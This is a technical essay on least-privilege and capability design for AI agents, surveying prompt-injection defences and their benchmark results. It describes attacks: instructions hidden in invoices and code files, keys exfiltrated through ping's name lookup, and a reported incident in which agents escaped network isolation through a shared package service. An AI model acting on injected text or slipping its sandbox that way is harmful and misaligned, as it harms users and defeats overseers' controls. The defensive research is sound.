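*The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, Saltzer's 1973 note about an early time-sharing system, credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with the principle that every program should have the least privilege it needs to do its job. A 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder extended the principle to users. Its main purpose, according to the 1975 paper as quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact.

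Desktop computers have mostly not applied the principle. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) gives the example of a Solitaire game, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and save a score. On the desktop systems of the time, it ran with all of its user's authority, so it could also delete the user's files or search their email. Phones are stricter. Android, for example, stops an app from directly opening files that belong to another app.

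How little authority a program can manage with depends on how it learns what to work on. Miller compares two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The shell passes cp two file names as strings, and cp opens the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With cat, the shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open, so cat needs no other file access. (Unix gives both programs the user's full authority anyway, so they differ only in the access they need.) A function that takes an account number from an agent is like cp, because its code must be able to pay any account the agent might name.

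### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells "a nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

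Hardy explains that checking the file name would not have been a good fix, because users had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories, and sometimes to the one that held the billing file. A check for the billing file alone would have missed other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

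The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the output file. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

Many services still work like the compiler. Alan Karp points out on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C that if a service uses its own credentials to read whatever resource a user names, it needs permission to read every resource any user might name.

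In a host with a pay function, the function's code is the deputy. It can move the user's money to any account, and it receives the destination as a string from an agent that may have copied it from a hostile email. This is ambient authority, which a program can use by naming a resource, without presenting a specific grant. openUrl has the same problem with web addresses. The catalog limits which functions the agent can call, but not which accounts or addresses it can pass to them.

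### Delegation, attenuation and revocation

According to the history *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966 in a design for a hypothetical operating system. Each computation had a list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it, for example read but not write. Programs referred to entries by number. The operating system kept the list, so a program could not write an entry for itself.

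Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. Miller applies the idea to programming languages, where an object in a running program can affect another only by sending a message on a reference it holds. After the program starts, an object can get a reference to another object by creating that object, by receiving the reference at its own creation, or by receiving it in a message from an object that already has it.

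Passing a reference in a message is delegation. If Alice holds references to Bob and Carol, she can send Bob her reference to Carol, and Bob can then use Carol too. But this gives Bob permanent and unlimited use of Carol. If Alice wants to grant less, she can attenuate the authority by giving Bob a reference to a small intermediary that forwards only some requests. If the intermediary also has a switch that Alice controls, she can revoke the grant later. Miller calls this the caretaker pattern and credits it to Redell, who described it in 1974. A version for payments could look like this:

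```python
def make_caretaker(payee, limit):
    state = {"enabled": True, "left": limit}

    def pay(amount):
        if not state["enabled"] or not 0 < amount <= state["left"]:
            raise PermissionError
        state["left"] -= amount
        payee.pay(amount)

    def revoke():
        state["enabled"] = False

    return pay, revoke
```

Alice gives `pay` to Bob and keeps `revoke`. The code only illustrates the pattern, because Python lets other code inspect a function and extract the payee. A language designed for capabilities would prevent that.

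Miller distinguishes permission, which covers what a program can act on directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. After revocation, Bob still has permission to call the caretaker, but he has no authority over the payee. Some researchers have claimed that capability systems can't support revocation because nobody takes Bob's reference away. Miller replies that they looked at permission when they should have looked at authority. An agent's authority, in this sense, includes every effect its messages can reach.

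### Testing the comparison

Functions in a catalog differ in how much they leave to the agent:

| Function | What the agent chooses | What the host has granted |
|---|---|---|
| openUrl(address) | Any address | Ambient authority over links |
| pay(account number, amount) | Any account | Ambient authority over the user's money |
| pay(payee handle, amount) | A payee the host has listed | A capability for each listed payee |
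| cancelThisBooking() | Nothing | A capability for one booking |

The function cancelThisBooking in the last row can be unforgeable, as a capability is supposed to be, even though anyone can write its name, because only the host can connect the function to a booking. Similarly, any program could write the number of a C-list entry, but only the operating system could add an entry to the list. A catalog function therefore works as a capability if it fixes its object and the host enforces its connection to that object separately for each agent and user.

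Another difference is that developers write most catalogs before anyone uses them, while a program's C-list changes as the program runs. Miller criticises sandboxes with fixed policy files because the least authority a program needs changes during its work. A host can reduce the difference by keeping the functions fixed and changing the objects they accept.

### Paying a saved payee

Suppose a bank's catalog contains pay(account number, amount), and its developers replace it with pay(payee handle, amount). When a session starts, the host makes a table from the user's saved payees:

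| Handle | Payee | Account, which the agent never sees | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | City Power | 40718823 | $200 |
| p2 | Alice Martin | 55120946 | $100 |
| p3 | Alice Marsh | 61930277 | $100 |

The agent receives only the handles and names. When it sends pay(p2, 60), the host:

1. identifies the session from the connection the message arrived on;
2. looks up p2 in that session's table, and refuses if there is no such entry;
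3. checks that the amount is positive and within what remains of Alice Martin's limit;
4. subtracts $60 from the limit and pays the stored account.

The host has to perform the check and the subtraction as a single operation. Otherwise, two messages that arrive together could both pass the check before either reduces the limit.

An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, but this table lists only three accounts. An attacker whose account isn't in the table can't receive a payment, whatever the agent sends. The limits also cap the total loss at $400 for any sequence of messages, which a schema that checks each payment separately can't do. Both guarantees hold as long as the host's code and table are correct. The limits should apply per user and per day rather than per session, since an agent that could open new sessions would otherwise get a new allowance each time.

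The agent can still pay Alice Marsh when the user meant Alice Martin, pay the same bill twice, or send $200 for a $20 bill. A saved payee may also be dishonest. A plumber the user paid last year could send an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to pay the full limit. Hardy's confused deputy problem has then moved from the host's code to the model. The handle specifies which grant the code should use, but the plumber can still get the model to choose that handle.

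The bank could get much of this protection by keeping account numbers and rejecting any that don't belong to a saved payee. For one user with one agent, that check would block the same destinations. Handles help more when several grants cover the same object. If the user allows $800 a month for rent and $50 to repay the landlord for a key, each limit can have its own handle, while an account number doesn't show which grant the agent means. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves in a formal model that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different, so the choice is not just one of notation.

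Either design fails if the developers later add addPayee(account number) to the catalog. An agent could add the attacker's account and then pay it with a valid handle. The host should let only the user add a payee, in a form the host draws.

### Why the handle can be easy to guess

Anyone can guess that p3 follows p2, but this does no harm because the session's table contains only entries the host has already granted to this agent. If the agent guesses p4, which isn't in the table, the lookup fails. In another customer's session, p2 refers to that customer's own payee. Miller compares C-list numbers to Unix file descriptors, the small numbers that programs use for open files. When a program asks to write to file 5, Unix looks up 5 in that program's own table.

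This works only if the host determines the session from the authenticated connection. If the host accepted a session number from the message, an attacker could guess that number instead. When several agents share a connection through an orchestrator, each needs its own table, and the host must be able to tell them apart reliably. The host also shouldn't reuse a handle within a session. If the user deletes Alice Martin and the host gives p2 to someone else, an old form that still contains p2 would pay the wrong person.

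Some systems rely on secret references instead. In Miller's language E, programs on different machines refer to each other's objects with long secret numbers, and anyone who learns the number can use the object. A "share by link" address for an online document works similarly. Such references are a poor fit for an agent, because it can repeat anything in its prompt to an attacker. If the agent reveals p2, however, the attacker can't use it without access to the agent's session.

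### The powerbox

The host could fill the table with all the user's saved payees, but most tasks need only one. Capability researchers developed a way to determine which resource a task needs from a choice the user already makes. When an application needs a file, it asks the system to show a file dialog. The system uses its own authority to list every file in the dialog, then gives the application access only to the file the user picks. The component that draws the dialog and hands over the access is called a powerbox.

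Miller describes two systems that work this way. In CapDesk, an experimental desktop, opening a file with an application also gave the application permission to use that file. Polaris applied the idea to ordinary Windows programs by running each one in a separate account with little authority. When a user opened a spreadsheet in Excel, Polaris gave Excel's account access to that spreadsheet. Miller reports that Polaris users regularly left macros turned on, because a malicious macro could no longer reach their other files.

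When an agent builds an interface, the catalog could offer a PayeePicker component whose schema contains no list of payees. The agent decides where the component goes. The host opens its own dialog, shows the saved payees, and adds the user's choice to the session's table. The agent receives a handle for that payee and learns nothing about the others. The same design would help with the email to the wrong Mike, since the user would pick Mike from their own contacts.

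A user's choice in A2UI's ChoicePicker can't count as a grant, because the agent supplies the options. The agent could label an option "Alice Martin" and attach Alice Marsh's handle to it. The choice would count only if the host wrote the options and connected each one to its object.

A powerbox has an advantage over the approval prompts that tired users click through, because the user picks something the task needs instead of being interrupted to approve a decision someone else has made. But the agent can still mislead the user by writing "Choose your landlord to receive your refund" in its own part of the screen. The user must also be present to choose, so a powerbox doesn't work for an agent that pays bills overnight. The user has to grant that agent limited authority in advance.

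### Can an agent hold a capability?

Classical designs trust a program to use its capabilities properly, which seems unwise when the program is an agent. Hardy's compiler is safe only if it uses the statistics capability just for statistics. Miller's Alice has to use good judgment when she gives Bob access to Carol. A programmer can read the compiler's code to see what it does with each capability, but nobody can do the same for a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) advises developers to treat the model as untrusted.

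The session table removes part of the problem because the host keeps the account numbers, passwords and access tokens, and the agent has only names for them. Delegation can also go through the host. If a travel agent needs a hotel agent to pay a deposit, it sends the host a request to copy one entry into the hotel agent's table with a lower limit. The host can refuse, or it can record the grant and revoke it later. This is less flexible than letting agents pass references freely, and it makes the host a larger part of the trusted computing base. The host still can't ensure that the agent chooses the right handle, so the limits on each entry matter more than they would for a well-understood program.

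### Who decides what the task needs?

A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's purpose changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, with no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read the discussion but no longer needs to comment. A good summary might also cover another issue that 745 depends on, but the agent learns about that issue from text that an attacker could have written.

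Someone has to turn each request into a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context and working out a new policy for every task. They regard this as secure but limiting, since the agent loses the context from its earlier work. If the agent keeps its context, hostile text in it may influence the next policy.

A language model could write the policies, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that nothing guarantees they will be right. Ideally, the policy and the user's request would agree on every action in every state the system can reach. No program can check this directly, because the request is in ordinary language and words such as "sensitive" depend on context. The paper leaves the problem open. It also notes that enforceable policies usually cover a well-defined set of actions, which agents with open-ended tools lack. A declared catalog provides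 such a set, but it doesn't determine which of those actions the user wanted.

A host can limit the harm a bad policy allows. Let H be the effects that the host's developers permit for any task, and T the effects that a model-written policy permits for the current task. If the host enforces both, the agent can cause only effects in H ∩ T. This guarantees that the agent stays within H even if T is too broad. T lowers the odds of harm within H, but the task fails if T is too narrow.

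Miller argues that nobody can allocate least authority for a whole system centrally, because that would require understanding the duties of every part. The payee example similarly divides the work between the bank's developers, who know what limits are sensible, and the user, who knows which Alice to pay. The model's prediction about the task can then narrow the grants further.

### Harm from permitted combinations

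Permissions that are each harmless can combine to cause harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that began with instructions, hidden in a code file, to read secret keys from another file and then run ping, a command that tests whether a computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping. Ping looks up a computer's name before contacting it, and the agent had put the keys in the name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server.

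The paper also discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran in isolated environments but could download software packages through a shared service. That service could make requests to the internet, and the agents used it to get around their network restrictions. In Miller's terms, they had permission to use only the package service, but their authority extended to whatever that service could reach.

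A small catalog makes such combinations easier to look for. The host's developers can make the worst-case assumption that anything the agent reads may influence anything it sends. If a catalog has six functions that read private data and four that send data out, they have 24 pairs to consider. They can then remove a function, or make sure that no session grants both functions in a dangerous pair. Longer chains are harder to find, because one function may store data that another reads in a later session.

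An assistant that arranges meetings has to read the user's calendar and send email. Access control can only allow or refuse each function, but the harm depends on which information ends up in the email. Information-flow control labels data and tracks the labels, but a language model mixes everything in its prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that the only safe assumption at present is that the model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. This assumption is very restrictive, because after an agent has read a few private documents, nearly everything it writes counts as private, including the time of the meeting.

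## How well do capability-based defences for agents work in tests?

The meeting assistant's problem arises because the same model reads text that may be private or hostile and decides which tools to use. Some research systems give these jobs to separate models, so that hostile text can't change the plan. Others keep the ordinary agent and check every tool call it makes. Researchers have tested most of these systems on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, but with different models, policies and corrections to the scoring.

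### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the plan before any model reads outside data. If a user writes, "Pay Ace Plumbing's latest invoice and email Sam the amount," CaMeL plans the payment and the email before any model reads the invoice.

1. A privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but never the invoice. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

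```python
invoice = latest_email(sender="Ace Plumbing")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total due?", invoice)
pay(payee="Ace Plumbing", amount=amount)
send_email(to="Sam", body=amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the total. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the invoice can't make it pay or send anything.
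4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and its permitted readers. The amount came from Ace Plumbing's email, so its readers are the user and Ace Plumbing.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against a policy.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They describe what may happen to a piece of data, whereas a capability in the older sense lets its holder use a resource.

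The program sets the tools, their order and the payee before any model reads the invoice, but the plumber's hidden text can still change the amount. If the quarantined model returns 200 for a $20 bill, the program pays $200 unless the policy limits payments whose amount came from an email.

The message to Sam causes the opposite problem. Sam isn't one of the amount's permitted readers, so a strict policy blocks an email the user explicitly asked for. The policy could make an exception when the user specified the recipient. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of exception, which assumes that a disclosure is intentional if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it.

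### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, applies the same separation more selectively. Its planning model works step by step and sees the results of its tool calls, but software replaces each untrusted field with a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, or inspect them itself. If it inspects them, everything it writes afterwards carries the contents' label.

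Each label records who may read the data and whether an outsider could have written it. When a program combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two. The result is also untrusted if either piece is, so one untrusted sentence in either document makes the whole summary untrusted.

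A policy can then use two basic rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential tool call only if no untrusted data influenced it. The confidentiality rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A finer version of the integrity rule lets an email's body contain untrusted text if trusted text determined the tool and the recipient.

FIDES can also record how much information a value can carry. Suppose the user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in recent emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner inspects only that bit. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A hostile email can still add a false meeting to the calendar, but it can't send the planner instructions. A policy should make this exception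 only for actions that do little harm.

Costa and colleagues show in a formal model that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that a fixed sequence of steps can't copy secrets into public data. Formally, if two states of the stored data agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets, running the same sequence on each must produce states that also agree on everything public.

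The property doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent books a clinic only when the user's records show an illness, the booking reveals the illness without copying any record. Timing can also leak information. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent leaks through the agent's choices, but in practice it would forbid nearly every public action after the agent had read something private.

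Both designs also trust the user's message. If a user pastes a hostile web page into the request, CaMeL's privileged model processes it as part of the instructions. Neither design ensures that the text the agent produces is true. An email can cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary, which the agent will then deliver to the right person.

### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo simulates four settings: the messaging service Slack, a bank, a travel-booking site, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. It has 97 user tasks. To test security, it pairs each task with attackers' goals in the same setting and plants hostile instructions in data that the agent's tools return. Version 1.2.2 has 949 pairs of task and goal.

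The benchmark has three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share it completes when hostile text is present. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The hostile text usually follows a fixed template that presents the attacker's goal as important instructions. Costa and colleagues used a version that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The later benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026) also uses a generic template by default. A low attack success rate therefore shows only how well a defence handles the template used in the test.

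AgentDojo's automatic scoring is also sometimes wrong. It can count an attack as successful even though the defence blocked the tool call. Costa and colleagues checked the recorded successes by hand and found that all 14 against one of their protected planners were misjudged or harmless. Some user tasks also pass when the agent guesses correctly or does nothing. A difference of about one percentage point between two defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

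### CaMeL blocks attacks but fails many tasks

Two papers tested CaMeL alongside other defences and found that, with CaMeL, almost no attacks succeeded but many tasks went unfinished. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with three agent models and compared it with Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a policy.

| Agent model in *Kairos* | CaMeL: attacks that succeeded | CaMeL: tasks solved without attack | Progent: attacks that succeeded | Progent: tasks solved without attack |
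|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 38.0% | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| Second | 0.4% | 40.4% | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| Third | 0.0% | 26.5% | 8.0% | 31.8% |

*AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and no attack succeeded. When there was no attack, CaMeL solved 30 per cent of tasks, less than half as many as the undefended agent. *AgentSys* proposes a rival defence, so its researchers had less reason than CaMeL's developers to tune CaMeL. The direction of the results is still the same for all four models.

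The few attacks that succeeded in *Kairos* may not mean that CaMeL's checks failed, because some AgentDojo attacks change only the agent's written answer, which neither the fixed program nor the policy controls.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the agent has to read before it can decide what to do. Their classification helps explain why this kind of defence loses so much utility.

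| Setting | No model needs to read the data | A model reads the data, but the plan stays fixed | The plan depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Forwarding three emails belongs in the first column and summarising them in the second. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. This is a convenient way for the user to have bills paid, but a system that tracks trust can't distinguish it from a prompt injection. A better model won't solve this problem. Someone has to decide that the file is trustworthy, or that instructions from it may cause certain payments.

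FIDES loses fewer tasks than a simpler way of enforcing the same kind of policy. These figures are for GPT-4o without attacks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

When the ordinary agent has to obey the policy, the average share of tasks it completes across the four settings falls from 84 per cent to 42 per cent. FIDES completes 50 per cent under the same policy. In the attack tests, Costa and colleagues counted 152 real successes against the ordinary agent without the policy, 21 against FIDES without it, and none against either agent with it. The policy therefore provides the security, and hiding untrusted data recovers some of the tasks that the policy would otherwise block.

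A more capable model reduces failures caused by poor planning. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need. FIDES solved 68 per cent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

The AgentDojo test favoured FIDES because the data labels covered every place where hostile text could appear. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data would have no such list of attacks, and one field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attack through without breaking any rule.

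### Letting a model write the policy

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, whereas Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work with existing agents. It is a separate program between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For example, a rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Because the rules use JSON Schema, a Progent policy is like a declared vocabulary with a narrower catalog for each task.

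A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose changes after each tool call. That is risky, because by then the model may have read hostile text. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether

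A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

for the proposed policy P′. If so, the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools, which someone has to approve. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows that instruction and proposes adding `send_email`, the solver also reports that change as an expansion of the policy.

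Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. Their proof relies only on the check, so it holds whatever the model proposes. But a narrower policy isn't necessarily a good one. If the current policy allows Slack messages to anyone, a hostile tool result could lead the model to propose a policy that allows messages only to the attacker. The solver would accept the change, because the old policy already allowed those messages.

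The solver also can't distinguish a legitimate expansion from a hostile one, so the approver has to decide. Only 6 per cent of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, which should reduce fatigue. People can still approve unsafe requests, though, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did.

In Progent's best-known result, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with little effect on utility. Shi and colleagues had set the software to approve every expansion of the policy, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the policies that GPT-4o wrote rather than from monotonic confinement. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

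Other teams measured higher attack success rates for model-written policies, such as the 5.4 to 11.5 per cent in *Kairos*. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that try to make the agent prefer a particular hotel, because they consider them outside Progent's scope. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with hand-written policies on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and observed no successful attacks. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7 per cent of banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of workspace tasks. The rule-matching software worked the same way with both kinds of policy, so security probably depends mostly on who writes the rules and how carefully.

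*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, that people make mistakes when writing them, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax them. The solver check prevents this relaxation only when the approver refuses the expansion.

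### Checking where each argument came from

A rule that lists acceptable values fails when nobody anticipated the right value. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, found this when they ran Progent themselves. Its model-written policies often restricted arguments to values the model predicted from the request, which blocked legitimate calls. Their own system, AgentCap, instead checks where a value came from.

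Developers write AgentCap's policy in advance. When the agent proposes a tool call, it also states a purpose, such as `pay_bill`. AgentCap then makes seven checks:

- It has not already isolated this agent for suspicious behaviour.
- The tool is in its catalog.
- Protected arguments, such as a payee, appear in a trusted source.
- The policy permits the tool for the stated purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
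- The agent has completed any required earlier steps, such as reading the balance.
- The new permission wouldn't create a forbidden combination with permissions the agent already holds.

If the call passes, AgentCap issues a signed token for that action, resource, agent and session. In the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. A gateway checks the signature and limits before it runs the tool. An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session, but the copy can't have a larger budget or a later expiry. This is the attenuation that Miller described, with a signature to prevent forgery.

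The trust score starts at 0.8 and loses 30 per cent of its value after each suspicious event. AgentCap revokes everything when the score falls below 0.3, which takes three events (0.27). The stated purpose gives little protection on its own, because it comes from the model and can be false.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 per cent to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. Benign utility fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark with 1,054 attacks, AgentCap cut the rate from 23.2 to 8.6 per cent with GPT-4o and from 12.0 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4.

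The two zeros can make the policy look more protective than it is. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used the same policy for both models, and the checks don't depend on which model proposes a call. The GPT-4o results show that the policy allowed some harmful calls, which GPT-5.4 didn't make in these tests. Some of the attacks that still succeeded changed only the agent's text. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from unlabelled fields. The researchers ran each setting only once and wrote the policies after reading the benchmark's user tasks, although they didn't change the policies after seeing the results.

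### Giving each field its own source

AgentCap checks whether a protected value appears in some trusted source. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) introduces IntentCap, a system with a stricter rule that specifies which source may supply each field. The user's request determines the goal, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions determine the procedure. Tool descriptions determine how to call each tool, and the results of earlier calls supply observed data.

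In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the work in one new issue in a named GitHub repository. The tables' contents may come from the PDFs, but only the user may choose the repository. A model proposes a short-lived lease that specifies the operation, its arguments, a limit of one issue and an expiry time. A deterministic checker looks for the lease's repository name in the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF has led the model to name an attacker's repository instead, the checker finds no match and refuses the lease.

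The model can propose anything because the checker makes every decision. The checker still depends on the code that labels each source and works out what the user has authorised. A document the user pastes into the chat is hard to classify, and the prototype doesn't let such text fill fields that carry authority.

Zheng and colleagues tested IntentCap's checker by replaying 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and it accepted nothing unsafe. When they made it treat all the sources as one trusted context, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94 per cent). The checker's protection clearly depends mostly on keeping the sources separate. But replaying recorded events can't show whether a working agent would finish its tasks, and Zheng and colleagues leave to future work live attack rates, delays and attacks designed to defeat IntentCap.

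In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a schema without any check on where values came from, using 192 cases in which an agent read text that an attacker could write. Requiring schema-valid output stopped the agent from calling malicious tools, but in all 192 cases the attacker's text still filled a protected field and the unauthorised call ran. The cases were built to expose this problem, so they don't measure how often it happens, but they show that a schema does little to control a value's origin.

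Santos-Grueiro's CXI system handles a proposed action in six steps. It converts the action into one exact record, checks that each protected field has an acceptable source, and checks the effect the action would have. It then confirms that the action is allowed now, uses up a one-time permission for it, and runs it. If anything in the record changes along the way, the permission no longer matches and the action fails.

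When a coding agent reads a log from a failed test, the log may identify the broken file. Trusted code can validate that file's path and release it for the path field only, so the log can't be used to choose the tool or mark a change as approved. For a code patch, CXI authorises the exact change the patch would make to a particular version of the repository, because the same patch could have a different effect on another version. Each permission works only once, which prevents hostile text from making the agent repeat an action. A rule about arguments can't prevent this, because each repetition has valid arguments.

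CXI let no unauthorised action through in 400 live coding episodes, and the agent completed 231 of the tasks. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 lacked authorisation for the effect, and 35 ran but didn't solve the task. Santos-Grueiro gives no matching figure for an undefended agent, so it isn't clear how many more tasks the agent would have completed without the defence.

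### What the defences cost

Checking a policy takes almost no time. AgentCap issues a token in a median of 0.07 milliseconds and verifies one in 0.08. Extra model calls take much longer. FIDES adds a turn whenever the planner queries hidden data. CXI's requests took 9 to 15 seconds with commercial models on AgentDojo, because each case needed one model call to read and another to write.

Writing the policies also takes work. For 24 kinds of action, Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields and write 141 tests for the code that validates values. A first review found 18 problems, half of them serious, including harmful effects the policy had missed and approvals it accepted in ordinary language. A host with a small catalog has fewer fields to classify, which is a practical advantage of a declared vocabulary.

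| System | Who writes the policy | When authority is fixed | What software enforces without a model | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Developers; a model writes the program | Before any model reads outside data | The program's steps, the tags and the policy | More than half of tasks with GPT-4o-mini |
| FIDES | Developers, who also label the data | Rules in advance; labels change as the agent reads | Label tracking and the policy | From 84% to 50% of tasks with GPT-4o |
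| Progent | A model, with optional fixed rules from people | At the request, with later updates | Rule matching and detection of expansions | Little in its developers' test; about 13 points in AgentCap's |
| AgentCap | Developers | Rules in advance; a token for each call | Seven checks and the token's limits | 3 to 7 points on AgentDojo |
| IntentCap | A model proposes leases within the user's limits | For each task | Which source fills each field | Not measured with a live agent |
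| CXI | Developers | For each action | Sources, exact effects and one-time use | No undefended comparison |

### Proofs, measurements and adaptive attackers

Explicit secrecy in FIDES and monotonic confinement in Progent are mathematically proven for every output a model could produce, but neither rules out harm that the labels or the policy permit. AgentCap, IntentCap and CXI also make their decisions with deterministic software, but their developers support their claims mainly with tests of that software. All the utility figures and attack rates, including attack rates of zero, are measurements rather than proven guarantees.

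Only the Progent paper reports testing its defence against text written to defeat it. The tests used three kinds of attack, including an automated search for effective wording, while Progent approved every expansion. The attacks' success rate rose only slightly. A determined attacker might do better with more time, because the defence in that configuration still depended on a model's judgement.

*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks and compares them with the fixed template on several defences, including CaMeL. Rewording an injection should matter less against CaMeL or FIDES, whose checks don't interpret the wording, than against a model-written policy. An attacker who understood CaMeL or FIDES would look for an unlabelled field, an unprotected argument or a harmful action that the policy allows. A benchmark can reveal these gaps only if one of its tasks happens to involve them.

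## What can formal verification prove about a restricted agent?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a simplified model of one, always has a stated property. Unlike a benchmark, it can cover every input. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, message parsers and access-control software, and more recently to programs that decide which actions an agent may take. Each proof depends on assumptions, and attackers will look for any that are false.

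### Leaving the language model out of the proof

Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will always refuse a harmful instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a component that behaves unpredictably.

Researchers have verified a model's own actions in very small settings. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a tool for grid worlds, where a character moves between squares. The tool turns each situation into a prompt, records the action the model outputs, and builds a map of every situation those actions can lead to. A standard checking program then tests the map against a safety requirement. The result holds only for that model with a fixed random seed. An agent that reads email has no such map, because every possible email produces a different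 prompt.

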